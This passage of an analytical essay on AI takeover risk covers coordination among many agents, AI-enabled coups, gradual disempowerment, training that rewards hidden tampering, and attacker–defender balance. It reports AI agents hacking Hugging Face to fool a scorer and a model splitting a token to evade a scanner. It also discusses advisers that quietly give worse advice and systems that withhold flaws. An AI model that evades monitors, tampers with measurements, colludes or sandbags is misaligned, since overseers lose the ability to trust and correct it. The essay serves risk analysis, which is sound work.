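A hierarchy worked much better. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the final design, in which one agent planned the whole project and handed parts of it to lower-level planners. Each worker did a single task and reported back, without talking to other workers. The system ran for a week without human help and at its peak made about 1,000 changes to the code an hour. Hundreds of agents compiling code at once often overloaded the disk, which limited the system's speed. Dividing the browser into more independent parts made a later run several times as fast.

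Lin also found that the system worked best when it tolerated mistakes. When every change had to be perfect, one small error could stall the whole system as agents crowded in to fix it. An agent that checked all the work before it went in also became a bottleneck, so Lin removed it. The agents then made errors at a low, steady rate and fixed them later. A conspiracy could not rely on fixing its errors later, because nobody can take back a message sent to the wrong person.

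The experiment is good evidence that large numbers of agents can be productive when their work can be checked, but much weaker evidence that they can supply their own strategy. Agents followed their instructions to the end, sensible or not, and an early version of the browser had a basic design that could never have supported a complete browser. Lin blames the instructions, and writes that the "taste, judgement, and direction" in the research came from people. Lin still calls coordination a hard problem.

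Laboratory tests, mostly on models that are now old, suggest that coordination gets harder as teams grow. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tested teams of two to 100 agents and found that teams of 50 or more largely failed to coordinate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), the efficiency of each GPT-5-mini agent fell from 95% to 30% when the team grew from 10 to 20, although larger teams of competent models usually got more done in total. Accuracy can also fall as a team grows. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave algebra questions to teams of copies of one model. Two copies scored 61%, four scored 73% and eight scored 65%.

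*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares teams of language models with networks of computers, which have long had the same problems with conflicting changes, too many messages and delays caused by the slowest member. Engineers have learned to manage these problems in networks, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to build a large team. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that fixed roles and limited communication reduce coordination overhead, as they did for Lin.

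Newer agents have also organised themselves without anyone's help. OpenAI's agents did this before they attacked Hugging Face, but they shared a mistaken belief about how the scorer worked.

Copies of one model are especially prone to shared mistakes, because they have the same training and tend to misjudge the same things. Bay and Yearick borrow a formula from survey research to show how little a large sample is worth when its members resemble one another. If *n* estimates have errors with a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as accurate as that of

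n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent advisers, and so are a million. Bay and Yearick apply the formula to measuring how accurate a model is, but the same arithmetic would hold if an AI averaged its copies' estimates of whether a plan would work.

Using different models would help only to the extent that they made different mistakes. Iyengar found that two models from different companies tended to struggle with the same mathematics problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates. In another set of problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges. An AI that asked a million copies to review its plan for a takeover might get the same bad advice from most of them. It could also ask people, but it would have to hide what it was really asking about.

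## Routes in which people supply the plan or no one makes one

A person who wanted to seize power alongside an AI could supply the judgement that the AI lacked, while the AI supplied labour, hacking and weapons. The AI would not have to hide its plans from that person. A takeover might also happen without anybody planning it. Societies could hand decisions to AI one at a time because it was cheaper, or AI systems trained on short tasks could get better at hiding their failures until nobody could correct them.

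### Coups with AI helpers

Anyone who attempts a coup needs helpers, who can refuse to take part. In August 1991, a group of Soviet leaders that included the defence minister and the head of the KGB put President Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest and sent tanks into Moscow. They gave up within three days, partly because the elite troops they relied on would not storm the Russian parliament.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought wrote a 2025 report on how AI could remove this obstacle. Davidson describes two kinds of coup in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). In a military coup, officers use their troops to replace the government. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on their own power one by one, for instance by filling the courts with loyalists. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but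 by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

Davidson's account of military coups comes from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most try to end up on the winning side. The plotters' main task is to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded, which is why they seize radio stations. They may also call the top commanders to a meeting and announce that everybody in the room supports the coup. If no one objects, each commander takes the others' silence for agreement.

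A little arithmetic shows why an officer who hates the coup might still keep quiet. Suppose the officer thinks it will succeed with probability *q*. Resisting a successful coup costs the officer *C*, perhaps a prison sentence, and failing to resist an unsuccessful one costs *R*, perhaps a ruined career. Keeping quiet is safer if

q > R / (C + R).

If prison is four times as bad as a ruined career, the officer will keep quiet once the coup seems more than 20% likely to succeed. A small faction can therefore win against a majority that dislikes it. Davidson thinks a tenth of the armed forces might be enough.

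The same could be true of AI systems. Davidson says the plotters could win if 10% of the systems were secretly loyal to them and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Building AI that stays out of politics, which developers might think is the safest option, would give plotters the passive majority they need.

The table shows which parts of a coup AI could take over from people.

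| Task | Who does it now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Using force | Soldiers and police, who may refuse | Military robots could obey one person |
| Watching opponents | Officials, some of whom would object | AI could do it without objecting |
| Running the country afterwards | Civil servants, companies and workers, who may not cooperate | AI could replace many of them |
| Choosing the moment and the allies | The plotters | Little, if AI's judgement is no better than theirs |

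Cooperation after a coup matters because soldiers alone can't run a country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back. He thinks a government with sufficiently powerful AI might not have to give in. Robots could also make a difference in the United States, where soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution. Current law might allow military robots to be programmed to follow any order from the president.

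Forethought's report is mainly about AI that surpasses top human experts in several fields, including strategic planning, so it doesn't directly show that AI with ordinary judgement would be enough for a takeover. It names three dangers: an AI workforce loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to powerful AI. Superhuman strategy would matter most in the third, because the group could use it to outmanoeuvre opponents without anything comparable. An obedient robot army would be useful to a leader even if the robots had no more strategic sense than the soldiers they replaced.

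In this route, people supply the political judgement and most of the persuasion. Fairly ordinary officers have carried out many successful coups, so these people don't need to be geniuses. But military coups are very rare in mature democracies, and a plotter with AI labour could still choose the wrong moment. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. That estimate covers AI of any strategic ability.

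A coup like this would not be an AI takeover as long as the AI kept obeying its human leader, though it might be just as bad and last just as long. It could become one later, because a dictator who had replaced soldiers, police and officials with AI would have nobody to call on if the AI stopped obeying. To control a ruler it had helped into power, a misaligned AI might only have to seem loyal until the ruler no longer had human helpers, which takes deception and patience but little political skill.

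### Handing over control step by step

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control even if AI improved gradually and no AI ever tried to seize power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. That reason disappears once AI can fill these roles more cheaply.

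Each step could look sensible to whoever takes it. A company replaces its staff with AI and cuts its prices, so its rivals have to do the same. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to fear a strike. Culture may change too, because AI can produce most of what people read and watch. In the past, a movement that left its followers unable to work would have struggled to survive, but it could flourish in an economy that didn't need workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another, since wealth shapes culture and politics, and both affect who gets wealthy.

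This passive loss of control would count as a takeover only if people could no longer take their decisions back from AI systems. If they tried to and found that these systems ran everything they needed for the attempt, they would have lost control against their will, even though they had agreed to every step.

Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few people in charge. People would lose their wages, but some would still own companies and land, and AI could invest their money for them. Governments could tax AI systems' earnings. The heads of the leading states and AI companies are few enough to coordinate, and truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose power. The problems would appear slowly enough for people to respond. Davidson guesses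 that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Defenders of the theory reply that formal power can remain after real power is gone. One cites His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Centuries ago, the king had a good deal of say over customs duties and could spend the money. Officials now collect taxes in his name, but he has no real say. A critic answers that kings did not lose their power so smoothly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and Parliament's supporters drove out James II. On this reading, the monarchy's history looks more like an open struggle, after which later kings gave way because they knew what had happened to earlier ones.

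Both seem partly right. Force decided who ruled Britain, but the monarch's remaining powers then faded with little violence. Gradual disempowerment might need only that kind of fading if people had never had to fight AI for control. Another defender suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as being rich and powerful for a century and then leaving everything to their AI.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that these scenarios leave out resistance. He points out that in these scenarios feedback always makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people respond to what they think is coming. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise lead to mass protests or political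 conflict long before AI could run a country, and this might slow, redirect or reverse the handover.

This is a good reason to distrust any forecast of a smooth path from today's economy to human irrelevance, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička's own history of weapons includes the Manhattan Project, whose success led governments to spend far more on military science. Fear of a rival country could make governments adopt AI faster, even while their citizens protested.

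### Would bad judgement slow the handover?

People would probably stop handing decisions to an AI that made them badly if the mistakes were obvious. When Claude sold metal cubes at a loss in Anthropic's shop, anybody who looked at the accounts could see the problem.

But judging strategy is as hard for a customer as for a developer. A company can see at once that an AI manager is cheaper and faster than a human one, but may need years to find out that its decisions are worse. If an AI saves a company $1 million a year in salaries, and its poor decisions start costing $3 million a year after five years, the company is better off in total for the first seven and a half years. By then, its former managers have retired or found other work, and competitors that kept their human managers may have lost customers to cheaper rivals.

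Weak judgement would therefore slow the handover mainly in jobs where mistakes show up quickly. In other jobs, it might barely delay the handover but make the results worse. Companies could also split jobs up, with AI doing the work and people making the long-term decisions. Perhaps only a few thousand executives and officials would then be indispensable. Everyone else would have lost the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues consider so important, so if AI stayed weak at strategy, the result might be the concentration of power that Davidson expects.

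It would also weaken one of Davidson's reassurances, that truthful, superintelligent advisers could tell leaders when their present course ends in disaster. An adviser with human-level judgement could be truthful and still fail to foresee the disaster. To make the strongest case for the theory, Davidson imagines a world where most people use AI that is increasingly reliable on questions anyone can check but plays down future risks. Nobody has to design AI this way, because people like reading flattering forecasts, which take years to prove wrong.

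In this route, no one needs a plan for taking over the world. Managers and officials decide to hand over work to AI, and competition pushes them to do so. The AI does need enough practical judgement to keep companies and governments running, since people would have a strong reason to take back control if the economy kept breaking down. Average human competence would probably be enough, because most institutions operate at roughly that level now.

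### How training could reward concealment

In 2022, Christiano described how training AI on short, well-defined tasks could give it long-term goals by accident.

Suppose a company uses AI to write its software. The AI knows a lot about code, servers and users, all learned from quick feedback, but it understands long-term planning no better than a person. The company can judge the AI's work by reading the code and the AI's explanation of it, or by running the code and measuring what happens, including what users say in the first hour. Running the code is usually the better test, particularly if the AI is a better programmer than the people checking its work, so companies that want good software will tend to run the code.

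This also rewards an AI for making bad software look good. It could alter the logs, delete complaints, or manipulate users into leaving good reviews. The company may find out weeks later, when it talks to users directly or notices that they have stopped coming back. An easy response is to mark these cases as examples of what not to do and train the AI on them.

The AI could learn from this not to tamper with the measurements, or it could learn only to avoid tampering that people will discover later. The second lesson requires it to consider what people might find out next month, so the company has trained it to think further ahead when it only wanted good code. The company then catches subtler tampering and trains against that as well. If the company removes every failure it can notice and correct, the only failures left are those it can't correct, the most extreme of which is a permanent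 AI takeover.

Christiano argues that human-level ability at long-term planning would be enough for this, because the AI would use its much stronger short-term skills to stop people from discovering what it had done. He roughly guessed a 40% chance that tampering with measurements would become a significant problem if developers kept using much the same methods as in 2022. That estimate doesn't cover the longer-term concealment that training against tampering might produce.

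A made-up example shows how the selection works. Suppose that 80% of the AI systems a company might end up with tamper carelessly, 5% tamper only in ways nobody will discover, and 15% are honest. Each round of training removes half of the careless ones. After *k* rounds, the share of careful tamperers is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.5^k).

After ten rounds, careless tamperers have fallen from 80% to 0.4%, so the company thinks it has nearly solved the problem. But careful tamperers have risen from 5% to 25%. Encouragingly, honest systems have also risen, from 15% to 75%. The outcome depends on how common honest systems were at the start and whether undetected tampering scores better than honest work. If it does, the share of careful tamperers will keep growing. Real training adjusts one model instead of selecting from many, but it is under the same pressure.

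Christiano also described a more speculative way for long-term goals to arise. An AI that happened to have such a goal during training might behave well so that training would not change the goal, and people could then learn nothing about what it wanted from its good behaviour. Christiano said this could happen even if the AI were worse than people at long-term reasoning, and gave it a 25% chance of becoming a serious problem that simple fixes didn't solve.

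### Would companies notice?

One reader objected that tampering would have to stay hidden extraordinarily well. Even a superhuman AI would probably fail to cover up some of the damage, and companies would be alarmed when they found it. The reader compared a misaligned AI to a dishonest employee, whose fraud hurts the employer, rather than to carbon emissions, which mostly harm other people. Companies already spend a lot on preventing fraud. The reader also asked why many systems, each hiding its own failures, would add up to a takeover unless they cooperated.

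Another participant replied that companies would notice the failures but fix them in the wrong way. If standard training made an AI stop committing accounting fraud, most managers would be satisfied, and few would pay to find out whether it had become honest or only more careful. Overusing antibiotics is a similar mistake, because each prescription helps a patient today while resistant bacteria spread. Christiano agreed that tampering would cost companies money, so he expected them to train it away quickly, under strong commercial pressure to do so even if the method was risky.

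The objection does show that the mechanism would probably give people warnings, and some have already appeared. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog describes a case disclosed by OpenAI where a model tried to fetch the private answers to a problem. When a scanner detected the password-like token it was using, the model split the token into disguised pieces and put them back together later. Evading an automatic check within a single task is much easier than deceiving a company for years, but a developer who responded only by training the model not to split tokens would be taking the risk Christiano describes.

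The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems cooperated even though they were supposed to work separately, so AI systems may not need a shared long-term plan to help one another cheat on a test. Agreeing on when to stop obeying people is far more complicated, so this case doesn't show whether AI systems could cooperate in a takeover.

The unverifiable skill in this route is judging what people will discover later. Developers would unintentionally train this skill, because punishing the failures they discover teaches AI systems what people notice. But training would give the systems no practice at the last step, when they move from hiding failures to preventing people from correcting them. An AI would have to judge for itself when to take that step, which would be easier if people already depended on AI to tell them what was going on.

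### An AI that only wants a high score

Unlike the patient systems Christiano feared, the agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to do well on a test and seemed to care little whether anyone found out afterwards. Redwood Research argued in 2026 that even this narrow kind of misalignment, without any hidden long-term plan, could end in disaster. Redwood calls an AI *score-seeking* if it tries to get a high score from whatever is grading it, regardless of its instructions or the consequences.

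The first danger arises indirectly, through AI's role in safety research. If AI research speeds up, developers will rely on AI to make the next generation of AI safe. A score-seeking AI might hand in safety research that looks convincing but is wrong, and people might have no good way to tell. Even if they distrusted the work, they might not be able to do it themselves in time. The AI would not need any strategy for this. Safety research is partly an unverifiable domain, so weak AI judgement would make this outcome more likely. Successors built on such research might then have worse goals or more patience than the AI that helped build them.

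Redwood Research also thinks score-seeking could lead directly to takeover. A sufficiently powerful AI might find that the most reliable way to get a high score is to take control from the people who award it. OpenAI's models broke through several layers of real security without hesitating, even though probably nobody had ever rewarded them for hacking an outside company. A much stronger model might do the same to the world's defences if it found them equally weak.

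Redwood Research considers a score-seeker less dangerous than an AI that schemes over the long term. A score-seeker has little reason to sabotage research into its own goals, and because it is careless about getting caught, people would probably get further warnings. It would also need to be somewhat more capable than a schemer before it could take over. The obvious remedy is to train against each kind of cheating as people discover it, but this brings back the problem Christiano described and might eventually turn a score-seeker into a schemer.

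The same commenter agreed that an AI could do severe harm without a hidden plan, but saw a large gap between this incident and a takeover. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. The idea that the models were seeking a high score was also a guess based on their behaviour, and there was no evidence that they wanted power in other situations. The commenter called the path from cheating to takeover a coherent threat model, but said the incident did not establish it.

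METR and Redwood Research's later investigation strengthened part of the argument by finding that the agents were mostly trying to fool a scorer. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last. But the investigation covered only one episode, and the commenter's main doubt remains. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, and a true rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. It also raises the question of whether the AI would have resisted being turned off if a shutdown would have lowered its score. Nobody tested this, though the answer matters more to the argument than the agents' hacking ability.

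If AI stays weak at strategy, the indirect danger seems more plausible than the direct one. In the indirect case, any strategy comes from people, when they decide to rely on research they can't check. The direct danger requires an AI strong enough to win without waiting for a good moment, because nobody makes up for its lack of patience. An AI that tried to take control whenever this might raise its score would probably try too early, while people could still stop it.

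## Resistance by people who use the same AI

The skill an AI would need to take over depends on who opposes it and what tools they have. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak illustrates this with North Korea, which may have more than 50 nuclear bombs. If the country were moved 200 years into the past with its weapons, it might well rule the world. Today it is poor and isolated, because other countries also have modern weapons and far more of nearly everything else. People resisting an AI would likewise have AI, though they might not be able to rely on it.

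### What a takeover would have to beat

Barak and Edelman think that AI could take control only if two hypotheses were true. The first, which they accept for the sake of argument, is that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. The second is that, in several key fields, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful, so a country that used AI only for short, checkable tasks would be at a severe disadvantage. They doubt the second hypothesis. They think a takeover requires it because the AI would have to be stronger than future people with their AI tools, not just people today.

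Even if an AI with plans of its own becomes the best hacker in the world, defenders can look for the same flaws using a model that handles one short task at a time, as long as that model can hack just as well. The first AI would still have better long-term plans, but Barak and Edelman expect them to give it little advantage.

Barak and Edelman also suggested that developers might extract the useful short-term abilities from a system with long-term goals, much as AlphaZero inspired improvements to Stockfish, a rival chess program. Christiano doubted that anyone knew how to do this even in principle, and Edelman agreed that it would probably be extremely hard. Barak replied that extraction might not be necessary, since developers already train AI on short tasks. But Christiano's concern about tampering still applies, because training on short tasks might accidentally produce long-term goals.

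To examine the second hypothesis, Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and the other run entirely by AI. In the human-led firm, an AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss and explain that this would increase market share. The executive can follow this reasoning and later check whether market share rose. The AI-run firm's advantage would have to come from strategies too complicated to explain this way, and Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games.

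The history of chess is less encouraging for the human executive. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote that nobody seems to have held a major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would now be unnecessary. If AIs' strategic judgement were capped at human level, people's judgement wouldn't become unnecessary in this way. But a board might still prefer an AI executive that was equally good and much faster.

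In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra suggests that people might remain chief executives only on paper, because every rival firm would be letting AI make its decisions. Narayanan thinks the world is heading that way, but expects the change to take decades and isn't sure that it is a safety risk. He compares it to companies' dependence on the internet. He also questions what it would mean for an AI to be good at running a company when every competitor could use a copy of it.

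Narayanan's last point supports Barak and Edelman's argument, since an ability gives no advantage when everyone has it. But the point is about competition between companies, and if AI systems ran all of them, people could lose control of the economy no matter which company won.

### When the defenders are AI systems

Christiano thought Barak and Edelman greatly underestimated how hard it would be to stop or deter misbehaving AI. If AI is superhuman at short tasks, people will come to rely on AI to catch and contain other AI. If misalignment is widespread, those systems may join in disempowering people. Human societies can contain criminals partly because most people, including most police officers, want society to keep working. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems do nearly all the work, and they do not care whether people flourish.

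Edelman asked whether this objection assumed that the defending systems had long-term goals and would cooperate with one another. Christiano said it did. The objection applies if all the most effective AI systems have such goals and could each get what they want by acting together. Edelman also argued that hidden misalignment would have to occur extremely consistently, not just often, to refute their argument. Christiano agreed that things would be much better if only some systems were misaligned, but warned that people might not be able to tell which ones.

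A simple model shows how much depends on this. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* roughly equates intelligence with computing power, and argues that the present order can survive as long as defenders' AI dominates attackers'. Suppose that defenders start with a share *s* of the computing power on the two sides, and that a fraction *m* of their AI then changes sides. The ratio of defending to attacking power becomes

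s × (1 − m) / (1 − s + s × m).

If defenders start with 95% of the computing power, they have 19 times as much as the attackers. They could lose up to 47% of their AI to the attackers and still have more computing power. But if attacking is easier than defending, so that defenders need five times the attackers' computing power, they can lose only 12%.

Many defenders would also be using copies of the same few models. If one popular model had a hidden goal, all its copies would probably share it, so the fraction of AI systems working against the defenders might jump from almost zero to a third or a half. In the comments on a forum copy of *Six thoughts on AI safety*, Barak describes a world where only a fraction of AI systems are misaligned, "hopefully very small", and his argument depends on that fraction being small. He accepts that humanity would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence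 and it wanted to destroy us.

### How a ceiling would affect each side

Barak suggested giving AI systems different jobs, such as having one write code and another look for bugs in it. People would judge the results by simple measures, such as whether a change made a website faster. Christiano compared this to asking people who know nothing about software to oversee senior engineers at Amazon who care only about looking good that day. The engineers would argue about one another's proposals, and the overseers would have to decide who was right. Christiano was fairly optimistic that such a system could work to some extent, but thought this depended on how far the AI systems' expertise exceeded people's.

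A human-level ceiling would keep that gap small in strategy and also let people do without AI's strategic advice. If AI were a far better strategist than any human, a government resisting a takeover would have to either follow advice it couldn't assess or give up the best advice available. Under the ceiling, its own officials and generals would be about as good as AI, and if AI fell short of human level, they would be better. The government could rely on them without getting worse advice, though it would act more slowly.

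Speed might matter a lot in a crisis, though, so officials would be tempted to use the AI anyway. They would then have trouble telling whether its advice was honest. Suppose honest strategic advice works out 60% of the time, and a misaligned adviser deliberately lowers that to 50%. Officials would need the results of about 150 decisions to have an 80% chance of catching the misaligned adviser and only a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest one. While engineers can test that many pieces of code in an afternoon, a government may not face that many comparable strategic decisions in a decade.

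The misaligned adviser in this example only has to give slightly worse advice than it could, which doesn't require brilliant strategy. An AI could also influence decisions without giving any advice, if officials relied on it to summarise reports or search computer logs for signs of an attack. Someone could check a summary against the original documents, but people would be using AI because they didn't have time to read them all.

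A ceiling would also affect when the AI decides to attack. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* observes that many large surprise attacks, such as Pearl Harbor, did not advance the attackers' aims, and that better calculation might have led the attackers to call them off. An AI with only human judgement could make the same mistake. It would be more likely to fail than a wiser AI, but it might also attack when the wiser AI would have waited, and a failed attack could still kill a great many people.

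### Finding flaws and fixing them

Barak argues that better AI need not favour attackers, because it makes defenders more effective too. One side may gain more than the other, but not infinitely more. Very large attacks may also be disproportionately difficult. For instance, killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. Barak therefore expects that wiping out humanity would remain extremely hard.

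Christiano partly agreed about hacking. He called computer security an unusual field, in which defenders might eventually win even against a much more capable attacker, though they couldn't yet do so in 2022. He worried more about other weaknesses that would be harder to defend.

Since then, Anthropic has given defenders early access to a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme.

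Fixing flaws has been much slower, especially in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The table compares Anthropic's figures for May with those that Anthropic (2026) published in November. Coopersmith (2026) passed on the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
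|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week, and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw. That estimate probably overstates the problem, since many of the reports were recent and some were false alarms. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic had also listed nearly 38,000 possible flaws, most of which outside experts had not yet reviewed.

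VulnCheck, which sells data on security flaws, is more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts only 217 fixes, and just 15 new ones between early September and early November, when Anthropic's list grew by almost 12,000. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every flaw for which Anthropic knows of a released fix. Neither figure includes the fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make in their own products, which are a large and probably faster part of the work.

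The delay comes mainly from people, who have to confirm that each flaw is real, write a patch, and make sure it doesn't break anything else. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that control their own code can move faster. Anthropic's business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Careful checking before a report goes out also seems to help. Cornelißen's much smaller search has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of those flaws.

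An attacker can skip most of this work, because it needs only one working exploit and can ignore whether that exploit breaks something else. Attackers are also getting faster. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which leaves less time to release and install a fix. So when both sides use the same model, attackers may benefit more, because defenders have to wait for people to act.

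VulnCheck has identified 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and so far knows of attackers exploiting only two. That may be because defenders had a head start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. Anthropic is hopeful about the long run, because developers should eventually catch most flaws before release, but considers the time until then risky. An AI that planned to take over by hacking would therefore have a reason to act early, before it was strong enough in other ways.

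These figures also can't show whether Christiano's worry about the defenders is justified. Nobody knows how many flaws there are, so if a model searching for them left a few of the most useful ones out of its reports, the omission would be hard to detect from the totals. People could have a different model search the same code, but it might miss the withheld flaws, or have similar goals and withhold them too.

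Counts of flaws and patches also do not directly measure whether attackers or defenders would win a contest. In 2025, Narayanan said he would be more worried if attackers gained more than defenders as AI improved, but he saw no evidence of this in any field. He wanted to measure the balance with more contests like the one that DARPA, a US military research agency, finished in 2016. In that contest, automated systems attacked one another and had to respond to attacks in seconds. The Glasswing figures suggest that open-source projects are far from being able to defend themselves that quickly.

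### Making society harder to break

If people can't count on stopping every attack, they can try to limit the damage and recover quickly. Kapoor and colleagues call this resilience and consider it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want protections that would work even if some models were misaligned or in the wrong hands. They also think established institutions provide stability but need serious reform.

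Narayanan favors resilience because he thinks many other safety measures make the world more fragile. If society depends on no AI ever escaping, it will have no experience of dealing with escaped AI when one does. He would rather assume that every model can escape and copy itself. If weak models spread first, people can build something like an immune system and strengthen it as the models improve.

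Resilience seems especially useful against an AI that is good at hacking but ordinary at strategy. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week, or an electricity company that can run its grid by hand, has less to fear from a threat to shut down its computers, and its staff don't have to outwit the AI. Paper records and manual switches also contain no AI that could change sides, which partly answers Christiano's objection.

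An electricity company can run its grid by hand only while it employs people who know how. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of critical infrastructure in the United States, and that organisations are adopting it faster than they can guard against the risks. If this continues, the ability to run this infrastructure manually may disappear while people are still deciding whether to pay to keep it.

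The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI" (Woollaston, 2026, *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*). Time may be scarcer than money. Barak, who is more optimistic than Christiano about defence, points out that commercial aviation took 50 years to cut its death rate about a hundredfold. Experts knew by 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems still used it in 2020.

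Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. This would slow a takeover that depended on companies and governments handing over power, but it would also slow the building of defences. An AI that attacked through software wouldn't have to wait for people or organisations to change. Cotra similarly argues that regulation and cautious customers don't slow harmful uses of AI as they slow legitimate ones. She fears that AI companies will use AI mostly for their own research until its abilities are far ahead of what the public has seen, leaving too little time for a strong response.

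She also questions whether there would be enough small failures to learn from. If misaligned systems coordinated, people might see few of the minor attacks that are supposed to build up the immune system. Narayanan replied that if no warning came, it would most likely be because people hadn't measured the right things. This is a reasonable argument for better measurement, but it offers little reassurance about a case where no warning comes.

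Governments may also disagree about what to do. Narayanan recalls that SB 1047, a fairly modest AI safety bill in California, drew opposition from both powerful companies and scholars who objected on principle to government overreach. He concludes that governments would lose legitimacy if they imposed heavy restrictions because of speculative risks. Measures that also protect people against ordinary hackers and natural pandemics should be easier to agree on, since people can support them without believing in AI takeover.

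Even so, governments have often neglected such measures. Barak cites the COVID-19 pandemic as proof that they can mobilise quickly and impose harsh restrictions. Narayanan, speaking five years after it began, thought the world was still in a terrible position to face another pandemic, with or without AI. Both can be right, because the danger in 2020 was obvious and gave people plenty of reason to act. An AI waiting for a good moment to attack would give them much less reason.

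## How much a lasting ceiling would reduce the risk

Suppose AI became far better than people at hacking, mathematics and engineering, but never better than skilled people at strategy and persuasion. How much this would reduce the risk of takeover depends mostly on whether the AI's stronger skills could make up for its weaker ones. It could steal an account instead of persuading the owner to help, but it is hard to think of anything that would replace knowing when to attack. The estimates below assume that the ceiling would last, which is a separate dispute.

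### When one skill can replace another

Imagine that a takeover requires only two skills, which matter equally. Call the AI's verifiable skill *v* and its unverifiable skill *u*, and give skilled people without AI a score of 1 on both. One formula covers many ways of combining the two scores into an overall strength:

M = ((v^r + u^r) / 2)^(1/r).

The number *r* sets how easily one skill replaces the other. Economists use the same formula to describe how well machines can replace workers. When *r* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average (the arithmetic mean), so a gain in one skill offsets an equal loss in the other. As *r* falls, the weaker skill counts for more, until it alone decides the result. The table gives results for an AI whose verifiable skill is 100 times the human level.

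| How well one skill replaces the other | No ceiling (*u* = 100) | Human-level ceiling (*u* = 1) | Shortfall (*u* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully (arithmetic mean, *r* = 1) | 100 | 50.5 | 50.05 |
| Partly (geometric mean, *r* close to 0) | 100 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Poorly (harmonic mean, *r* = −1) | 100 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Not at all (the weakest link decides) | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |

People score 1 in every row, so an AI with a human-level ceiling could be anywhere from 50 times as strong as people to no stronger. Falling short of human level makes almost no difference if the skills can fully substitute for each other. If they substitute poorly, it reduces the AI from twice people's strength to a fifth of it.

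The rows also differ in the effect of further progress at verifiable work. Suppose *v* rises from 100 to 10,000 while *u* stays at 1. By the geometric mean, the AI's strength rises from 10 to 100, the same as if there had been no ceiling in the first place. By the harmonic mean, it stays just below 2, however much better the AI becomes at mathematics and code.

Equal weights are also an assumption. If strategy and persuasion together made up four-fifths of the weight, the geometric mean would fall from 10 to 2.5 with a ceiling, and from 3.2 to 0.4 with a shortfall. Nobody knows what it would mean to be 100 times as good at strategy as a person, so the numbers are useful only for comparing the rows.

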